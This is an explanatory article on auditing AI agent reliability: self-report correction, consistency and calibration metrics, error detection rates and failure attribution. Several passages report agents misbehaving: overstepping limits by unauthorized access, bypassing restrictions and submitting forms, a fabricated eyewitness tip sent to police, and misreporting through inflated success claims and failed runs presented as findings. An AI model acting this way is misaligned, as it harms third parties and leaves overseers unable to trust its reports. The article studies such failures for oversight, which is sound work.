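GPT-6 Astra's reports in CodeActionBench can serve as an example of an agent judging its own work. It claimed success in 57 of 75 attempts, so p is 0.760. It claimed success in 54 of the 55 attempts that succeeded, a sensitivity of 0.982. If a missing report counts as no claim of success, it made no such claim in 17 of the 20 attempts that failed, a specificity of 0.850.

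```
θ = (0.760 + 0.850 − 1) / (0.982 + 0.850 − 1)
  = 0.610 / 0.832
  = 0.733
```

This equals the true rate of 55/75. The match is exact only because the error rates come from the same 75 attempts. In practice, an auditor would measure the error rates on a small sample of runs with known outcomes, then apply the formula to thousands of unchecked runs.

The correction works only if the judge errs at the same rates in the sample and in the unchecked runs. In the benchmark's harness, Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 49 of 75 attempts, or 65.3%. Correcting that figure with Astra's error rates would give 60.5%, but the true rate was 49.3%. A separate model judge could cause the same problem if one agent writes more confidently than another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a GPT-5.4 judge on 164 labelled pairs of items and used the results to correct its verdicts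 on 65,704 pairs. The paper lists the assumption of equal error rates as a limitation.

Small samples add uncertainty. Astra's specificity is based on only 20 failed attempts in the auditor's sample. If three more of them had ended with a claim of success, the specificity would have been 0.70, and the same observed rate of 76% would have given an estimate of 67%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, the denominator is 0.15, and a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by almost seven points. The formula therefore can't give a reliable estimate when a judge does little better than chance, as most of Advani's judges did.

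The auditor also has to find out what really happened in the sample runs, preferably from independent records such as the payment company's list of refunds. If the operator picks the sample, it can choose easy cases in which the judge rarely errs. If the operator labels the runs from its own log, the error rates measure only how often the judge disagrees with that log.

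## Reliability across repeated runs and changed conditions

Two agents with the same correctly measured completion rate can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed when a task is repeated. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both complete 90% of their tasks on average. But if each repeats a randomly chosen task eight times, A has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding every time, and B has a 90% chance.

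The probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task is its pass^k. A tester who has run a task *n* times and seen *c* successes can estimate it by counting how many groups of *k* runs contain no failure, then averaging over all tasks:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 4 successes in 5 runs, pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of every task. The similarly written pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For eight attempts, it is above 99.99% for A and still 90% for B, so A scores higher on pass@8 even though B scores higher on pass^8.

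Which agent a buyer should prefer depends on the work. If a reliable check catches A's failures, a second attempt raises its success rate to 99%. B fails on the same tasks every time, so retrying never helps, but the operator can learn which tasks those are and give them to staff. Retrying is riskier for refunds than for code, because an attempt that seemed to fail may already have paid the customer.

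The two agents look the same in an ordinary log, because most tasks appear in it only once. In a log of 1,000 different tasks, each would have about 900 successes.

### Twelve metrics in four groups

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring such differences separately from the completion rate. Its twelve metrics cover four properties drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency (whether the system behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it keeps working when conditions change), predictability (whether it can predict when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are). Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

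| Group | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between two runs' mixes of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost or time divided by its mean |
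| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool errors ÷ normal success rate |
| | Environment | Success rate with renamed fields or new formats ÷ normal success rate |
| | Prompt | Success rate with reworded instructions ÷ normal success rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Probability that a success has a higher confidence than a failure (AUROC) |
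| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity in tasks with a violation |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one on which it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and agent B scores 1. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, the preprint's formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five runs. The corrected formula gives that task 0.36, so the preprint's consistency figures are too low.

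The outcome score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but in a short series, chance often produces an uneven split of successes and failures, which raises the score. On average, such an agent would score 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if the tester ran both agents the same number of times on each task.

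For resources, suppose four runs of a task cost 10 cents each and the fifth costs 60. The mean and the standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the score is exp(−1), or 0.37.

An agent that rarely succeeds can still get a high robustness ratio. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% after somebody rewords the instructions scores 0.90, as does one that falls from 20% to 18%. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under the changed conditions.

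### Confidence compared with the outcome

After each run, Rabanser and colleagues showed the agent its own conversation and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. To compute calibration, they sorted the runs into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its success rate. If bin *b* contains n_b of the N runs, then:

```
calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − mean confidence_b|

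Brier score = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (confidence_i − outcome_i)²
```

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Statisticians usually report the Brier score without subtracting it from 1, so lower is better. The table shows the scores for three hypothetical agents that each succeed in 70 of 100 runs.

| Confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
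| Always 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% for each success, 30% for each failure | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The second agent is perfectly calibrated, but an operator can't use its confidence to tell which 30 runs to check. The third is less well calibrated but far more useful, because an operator who reviewed only its low-confidence runs would find every failure. The third agent has the best Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates failures from successes.

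Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score depends on accuracy. If an agent always claims 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its success rate. A very confident agent therefore becomes more "predictable" by succeeding more often.

### Why safety stays out of the average

To measure safety, an AI judge, GPT-4o, read each run and looked for broken rules, such as refunding more than the customer had paid or skipping an identity check. Violations have a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a task with several counts only the worst. The two safety metrics combine into one score:

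```
safety = 1 − violation rate × average severity of violations
```

In the airline tests, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.60, so its safety score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.60 = 0.962.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, such as when an agent behaves safely 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat safety as a separate requirement that a good score elsewhere can't offset.

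However, the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks and one that commits a minor violation in 4% both score 0.99. A buyer should ask for the violation rate at each level of severity and a description of the worst cases.

The overall score leaves out safety, so a reader can't rely on it alone. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives this 2024 model an overall reliability of 0.70, although the model broke a rule in 64% of its tasks.

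### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, simulates airline customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

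Averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy (the share of runs that succeeded) ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The component scores support this conclusion. Between the least and the most reliable model, predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.84, but consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. Most of the difference in reliability therefore comes from predictability, the component most closely tied to accuracy.

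The τ-bench scores appear to come from three runs per task, although the paper describes five. According to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model's accuracy was 79.5%. This is 62 of 78 runs (26 tasks × 3), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs, a task scores 1 if the outcomes agree and 1/9 if they don't, so a reader can work out how many tasks had mixed results. For GPT-5.5 the answer is 5:

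```
(21 × 1 + 5 × 1/9) / 26 = 0.829
```

It must have completed 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks all three times, so its pass^3 is either 69% or 73%. By the same calculation, the score of 0.795 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* corresponds to 6 tasks with mixed results, so the difference between the two models' consistency scores amounts to one task.

The next table adds three Gemini models from Princeton University's *Provider* page on Google. The column of mixed tasks comes from the calculation above.

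| Model on τ-bench | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Mixed tasks (of 26) | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
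| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Claude 3 Haiku was more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly because it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks every time. A consistency score therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the second most accurate model in the table, but its discrimination was barely above chance, so sending its least confident runs to a human reviewer would work hardly better than sending runs picked at random. Across all 15 models, calibration has clearly improved with newer releases. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

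Open-ended tasks also made outcomes and costs less consistent. Princeton University's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5's overall consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

Most models coped well with technical faults, and 12 of the 15 scored at least 0.95, but few of these faults would have reached the agent. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout. According to the published pseudocode, the test software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before it passed an error to the agent. About 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore have reached the agent as errors. Scores varied more between models when the instructions were reworded, for example with typos and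 abbreviations, ranging from 0.76 to 0.96.

Some early results were wrong for reasons unrelated to the models' reliability. In GAIA, the agent could open a file that contained the correct answer or find published answers on the web, which would make it seem both accurate and consistent. Rabanser and colleagues blocked access to both for the final version. Errors in τ-bench's answer key made agents look less reliable than they were, because an agent that was rightly confident looked overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration was 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks and 0.77 on the 26 without such errors.

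Rabanser and colleagues also set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero where they could. Agents run at a higher temperature are likely to behave less consistently. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the scores may not hold for models released since then.

### What an operating log can supply

A buyer with a complete log can compute some of these metrics without running any tests, but the others require someone to deliberately repeat a task or change its conditions.

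| Metric | From an operating log | What a deliberate test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Yes, if the harness asks for a confidence and somebody establishes the outcome | Outcomes that are easier to establish |
| Compliance and severity | Yes, for rules that the recorded fields can settle | Rare situations that might tempt the agent to break a rule |
| Cost and time | Only the variation between similar tasks | Variation between runs of the same task |
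| Robustness to faults | Only a rough comparison of runs with and without real faults | The same tasks with and without faults |
| Outcome and action consistency | Hardly ever | Repeated runs from the same starting point |
| Robustness to new formats and wording | Hardly ever | Changes that leave the task itself the same |

The cost metric can reflect differences between tasks as well as inconsistency in the agent. If one refund costs the airline 2 cents in model calls and another costs 40 cents, the second customer may have had a complicated booking. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing runs of the same task, but an operating log contains few repeated runs.

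The effects of real faults are also hard to measure fairly. Long tasks involve more tool calls, so they have more timeouts, but they would fail more often even without the timeouts. Comparing logged runs with and without timeouts would therefore overstate how many failures the timeouts cause. Similarly, two customers who word a request differently usually want slightly different things, so a difference in results may not be due to the wording alone.

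Live tasks are hard to repeat. Once the agent has refunded the $686, a second run is a different task because the payment no longer needs refunding. To repeat the original task, the tester needs a copy of the airline's system and must reset it before each run. If the log records a hash of the starting data, the instructions and the list of tools, an auditor can confirm that each run repeated the same task. Testing on this scale also takes a lot of computing. According to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the first version of the study took 500 benchmark runs.

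Tamper evidence is useful for the confidence metrics. Without an outside checkpoint, an airline could wait for complaints and then lower the recorded confidence on every failed run, making the agent's confidence appear to predict its failures. Someone other than the agent also has to report whether each run succeeded.

### When agents take different paths

Some readers will object that an agent shouldn't lose points for reaching the right result in a different way each time. A coding agent may write the test first in one run and the program first in the next, with equally good results. Variation can also be useful, because an agent that can use several methods may succeed where an agent with only one would get stuck. A brainstorming tool that repeated the same ideas in every run would be faulty.

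Rabanser and colleagues accept most of this. They reply that their metrics measure behaviour and that the operator decides whether variation is desirable. An operator can give the path metrics less weight or exclude them from the average. They still consider consistent paths valuable where people have to audit the work, because each new sequence of actions takes effort to review and may fail in its own way.

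The reply is reasonable, but it makes the overall score less useful for comparing agents. An operator that chooses the weights after seeing the results can pick ones that favor its agent. Buyers should compare the separate scores or agree on the weights before testing.

The path metrics also don't distinguish harmless differences between runs from harmful ones. The order score falls if an agent looks up the customer's flight before the fare on one run and after it on the next, which harms nobody. It also falls if the agent checks the customer's identity before the refund on one run and after it on the next, although the second run is dangerous even when the customer is genuine. An operator that cares about the identity check should write the required order as a rule and count violations in the log, which is possible if the log records the sequence of actions reliably.

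Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary their order, and they interpret this as a weakness in planning. Average scores were 0.77 to 0.90 for types of action and 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Some of that gap comes from the metrics themselves, because two runs must have the same mix of actions to have the same order, but not vice versa.

### How much a finite number of runs can show

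Every rate from a limited number of runs is uncertain. If an agent succeeds in a share p of n independent runs, an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is:

```
p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 96% for its success rate. With 900 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to between 88% and 92%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs. The approximation is poor for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%.

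Repeating the same tasks adds less information than running new ones. Suppose a tester runs agent B five times on each of 20 tasks. B's five runs of a task always end the same way, so the tester has only 20 independent results and a margin of 13 percentage points, not the roughly 6 points that the formula gives with n = 100. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, the margin is between 9 points, if all 78 runs were independent, and about 16, if each of the 26 tasks counts as one result. The difference of less than 3 points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is far too small to rank them.

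Severe failures are rare, so a test may contain none. This doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the probability of no failures in n independent tasks is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − q)^n = 0.05
q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 clean tasks, the bound is 1%. If the airline's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, 300 clean tests are compatible with up to 100 severe failures a month.

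| Clean independent tasks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. Even for a much more modest target, such as one wrongful payment in 100,000 refunds, an operator would need 300,000 tests without a wrongful payment. The operator would do better to limit the damage directly, for example by having the payment tool refuse any refund larger than the original payment.

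In a test of 300 tasks, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. This gives an operator a reason to drop one bad run as a "technical error", so the log should contain every test the operator started.

### Shared causes and model updates

The 3/n rule assumes that tasks fail independently, and agents' tasks often don't. If the payment company renames a field, every refund that afternoon may fail for the same reason. A tester who runs 300 refunds in dollars won't find a bug that affects only refunds in yen. In the extreme case, if the 300 tasks form 30 groups of 10 that always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results, so the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

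Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that failures in real use can depend on one another and vary more than simple counting models predict. They recommend models that allow for clustered failures. An auditor can roughly check for clustering by using the log's timestamps to see whether failures bunch together on certain days or after certain changes.

Shared causes also weaken a common safeguard, a second agent that checks the first. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that ran on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their miss rates isn't valid. If each agent misses 5% of errors, together they miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, but 5% if the checker misses every error that the first agent misses.

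Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely include this information, whether measured in tasks, hours or tool calls. Three wrongful refunds could mean a failure rate of 1% or 0.01%, depending on whether the agent handled 300 refunds or 30,000. The log therefore needs to record successes as completely as failures.

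Updates limit how much evidence an operator can collect. According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim has to rest on results for the exact configuration in use. When the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, the operator should record the change and retest whatever it might affect. An airline that runs 300 tests a month without a failure would have 3,600 after a year, which suggests an upper bound of 0.08% on the failure rate. If it replaced the model after nine months, only the last 900 tests used the current one, and the bound is 0.33%. Older tests may still be informative if the change was small, but the 3/n rule can't determine how much weight to give them. The log has to identify the model version, prompt and tools for every run so that an auditor can tell which tests used the current agent.

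## Error patterns and the quality of decisions

A failure rate includes only the failures that somebody noticed. A script can count some errors from the log without judging the work, such as when a tool returns an exception (a message that a program couldn't continue), a request times out, or the agent refuses the task. Other errors look like correct work in the log. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, for example, the payment tool still returns "succeeded", just as it would for a correct refund.

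Advani sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their closing messages. The agent admitted failure in only 753 of them, so an operator that counted just those would have found 44% of the failures. In Advani's other dataset, agents stopped partway through 3,120 runs without writing any status, so a search for the status "fail" would have missed those too.

Some errors that an agent reports aren't mistakes. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the question to a human instead of inventing an answer. An agent that refuses a refund the rules forbid has also made the right decision. If an operator counts every refusal as an error, a careful agent can look worse than a reckless one.

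### Error rates and detection rates

If the checks raise no false alarms, the error rate in a log is the product of two rates:

```
logged error rate = true error rate × share of errors detected
```

| | Logged error rate | Share of errors detected | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Agent B | 6% | 90% | 6.7% |

Agent A appears to make a third as many errors as agent B but actually makes 50% more. If A's operator improved its checks until they caught 90% of errors, A's logged error rate would rise from 2% to 9%, even though the agent had not changed. An operator whose customers judge it by logged errors therefore has a reason not to check thoroughly.

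An operator can measure detection by planting known errors and counting how many the checks catch. Suppose A's operator plants 50 errors and the checks catch 10. The detection rate is 20%, but with so few planted errors the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 31%. A's true error rate could then be anywhere from 6% to 22%, so the operator can't be sure that A is worse than B. The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as real ones, because obvious ones would make the detection rate look higher than it is and the true error rate look lower.

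Counts of serious incidents depend on the search in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of the cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR.

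Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. The result is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, since a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

### Estimating what two checks both missed

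If two independent checks cover the same runs, their overlap shows roughly how many errors both missed. Suppose the first check finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second check found 12 of the first check's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all errors, its own 30 errors are 30% of the total, so the total is 100:

```
total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100
found by at least one check = 40 + 30 − 12 = 58
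missed by both ≈ 100 − 58 = 42
```

Theodoro's estimate of missing log entries uses the same reasoning. It depends on the checks being independent, so that the second check is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first found it. Two checks often find the same easy errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the checks specialise, for example one in refunds and the other in emails, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

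| Errors found by both checks | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 234 |
| 12 | 100 | 42 |
| 24 | 50 | 4 |

If there are 100 errors in total and both checks find the same 24 because those are easy to find, the operator will conclude that the checks missed 4 errors when they actually missed 54.

AI reviewers from two different companies may not provide independent checks. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different laboratories failed the same business task, they made at least one identical error in 71% of cases, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells AI evaluation services, and its figures are about models doing tasks rather than checking them. But models that misread a refund policy in the same way will probably also overlook the same violations of it.

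Checks of different kinds are more likely to be independent, but they can still miss the same errors. An airline could compare its refunds with the bank's records and also count customer complaints. Both checks would reveal a refund that never arrived, but they would miss one paid to a customer who wasn't entitled to it, because the bank's record matches the airline's and the customer has no reason to complain. The formula can't estimate the number of such errors, however many of the other kind the checks find.

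### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented eyewitness account to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the page did not describe the perpetrator.

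The form accepted the tip, so the run produced no error message. Anthropic's test logs and the police's tip records both contained the submission. But the police system had marked the notification email as spam, and no officer read it. For ten weeks, neither organisation knew that anything had gone wrong.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests, and reached this lower-risk test last.

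| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it and stops the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic replied that it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

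An error count for July, compiled in August, would have left out the tip, because the error was not discovered until September. By then the test had been running with the same fault for weeks or months. If a company counts errors by the date of discovery, this one belongs to September. If it counts by the date of the event, it has to correct July's count. Counting by event date also makes recent months look better than older ones, because reviewers have had less time to find the errors. A buyer should therefore ask for both dates and compare months only after reviewers have had the same amount of time to examine each one.

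Late detection also delays the remedy. Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them. If Anthropic had found the May application or the July tip immediately, it might have restricted form submissions before August.

### Sorting errors and finding where they began

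Operators sort errors into types to decide what to fix. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, provides an influential list based on about 150 trajectories from systems in which several agents work together. The list has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and weak checking of the result. Ignoring another agent's message belongs to the second group, and stopping before testing the work belongs to the third.

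A list like this is useful only if different people would sort the same errors in the same way. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Correcting for chance agreement matters when errors are rare. If two people each label 5% of runs as errors at random, they will agree on 90.5% of runs. An observed agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of only 0.16. Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88, which is high. But their annotators had refined the definitions together, so people who only read the definitions would probably agree less.

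The choice of error list also affects the error count. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, and one incident can involve all of them, so an operator could report it as one error or four. Suppose the airline's payment tool times out (a component failure). The agent skips the check that would show whether the refund went through (a failure in its working loop) and tells the customer that the refund is complete (a failure of conduct). A second agent, which should check the first, approves the message (a failure of the network of agents).

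Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases by what the model did:

- using a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool

According to Fortune, Anthropic also attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The four categories describe actions that a log can record, but persistence is a proposed cause of those actions. It explains the link shorteners better than the police tip, where the published accounts mention no such restriction.

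To fix an error, an engineer has to find the step that caused it, which is often earlier than the step where it became visible. If an agent opens the wrong customer's booking at step 3 and the payment tool rejects the refund at step 7, the log records an error only at step 7. Researchers therefore look for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

AI models have had difficulty identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested several methods on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. Dai and colleagues found that newer models can usually do an easier task, which is to name the software fault that a coding agent worked on. A panel of five people,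 deciding by majority, did so in 11 of 14 tasks. But an engineer would still need to find where the repair went wrong.

The models' answers also relied heavily on the agent's own account. Only 41% to 69% of the passages they cited contained anything besides the agent's own words, and 4% to 15% of their quotations weren't in the material. An engineer should look up the cited passages before accepting a model's diagnosis.

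Advani points out that methods for locating errors start from a run already known to have failed. They can't help with silent errors until another check finds them.

### What a cluster of errors can reveal

An engineer can use a cluster of similar errors to decide where to look first. If most wrong refunds involve bookings with two passengers, the agent may be reading the wrong passenger's fare. But a cluster can also appear because some cases are checked more often than others. Suppose a log shows errors in 5% of refunds above $500 and 0.5% of smaller ones. If staff review every large refund but only one in ten of the small ones, the agent may be making errors in 5% of both.

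Even a real cluster of failures can mislead readers about its cause. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for the research organisation Epoch AI. The agent had set the limit on the models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It counted the failed runs correctly but reported them as an important finding about what the models could do.

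An engineer can test a suspected cause by changing only it and rerunning the task. In this experiment, that would have meant raising the limit. One successful rerun proves little, because an agent can succeed on a second attempt by luck. If the agent succeeds in 4 of 20 reruns from the original step and 16 of 20 from the corrected one, the step very probably contributed to the failure. It may not be the only cause, since another correction might have worked as well.

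### Judging a decision by what the agent knew

The quality of a decision depends on what the agent knew, or could have found out, when it made the decision, regardless of the outcome. An agent that checks a customer's identity and follows the refund policy has decided well even if the customer later proves to be a fraudster with convincing papers. Skipping the check would be a bad decision even if the customer were honest.

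Suppose an agent is 98% sure that a claim for $686 is genuine. It can pay at once or ask a human, which costs $10 in staff time and, to keep the example simple, always exposes a false claim:

```
expected loss if it pays at once = 0.02 × $686 = $13.72
expected cost if it asks a human = $10.00
```

Asking is the better decision. But if the agent pays at once, the outcome will be fine 98 times in 100, and an outcome-based metric will count each of those payments as a success. At 99% confidence, the expected loss from paying is only $6.86, so paying becomes the better decision. Judging the decision therefore depends on the agent's confidence, which the agent has to state beforehand and which is useful only if it is well calibrated.

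To judge the decision later, a reader needs four things from the record:

| Content | In the refund case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The booking and payment data that the agent had received | A reader blames the agent for missing a fact that arrived later |
| Options | The tools and permissions it had, including a transfer to a human | Nobody can tell whether a better choice existed |
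| Stated confidence | 98%, recorded before the payment | The operator supplies a convenient number afterwards |
| Rules in force | The version of the refund policy that applied that day | A reader applies a later version |

The Agent Flight Recorder captures most of the information and the rules, because it records the documents an agent used and the version of each policy check. The eight things it records don't include the agent's confidence or the options it rejected. A reader can partly reconstruct the options from the list of tools, if the log includes it.

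The police tip shows why outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of decisions. Anthropic reports that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact", and for the tip this was partly because a spam filter caught the email. The model had still claimed to have seen someone who matched a description, when the page it was viewing contained no description.

A high compliance score doesn't prove that the decisions were good either, because a list of rules can only cover the situations its writers thought of. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but didn't ban filling in and sending forms. A check of the run against this list might well have found no violation.

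In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Novaknown quotes the company's explanation that Claude sometimes submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. If the website gave it good reason to expect one, submitting the form was more excusable than the false tip. A reader could judge that only if the record included the page as the agent saw it.

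### Successes that broke procedure

An agent can also reach the right result by the wrong route. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a "corrupt success" and measured how often it happens on τ-bench. Three models served simulated retail and airline customers, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5, one of the three, then judged every run, including its own, with the company's policy and the expected solution to hand. A success counted only if the run passed six tests:

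- the agent's actions followed the policy
- it described the policy correctly
- it had really done what it claimed to have done
- it reported prices, dates and other data correctly
- it respected the customer's stated wishes
- it answered the customer's direct questions

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate with all six tests passed | Share of successes that failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|
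| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The six tests changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral-Large-3 completed more tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking but completed far fewer properly. They also lowered measured consistency. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but on only 24% when every attempt also had to pass the tests.

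The range of 27% to 78% can include successes in which the agent broke no company rules. The last two tests are about service, and an agent can fail two others by misdescribing a policy or misquoting a price. In the airline runs, actions that violated the policy made up only 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model. All violations count equally, so omitting a detail from an answer disqualifies a run just as issuing a forbidden refund does.

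Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline runs by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. Some of the false alarms came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". This check covered only runs that GPT-5 had flagged, so it can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. If GPT-5 was lenient towards its own runs, the 27% figure is too low.

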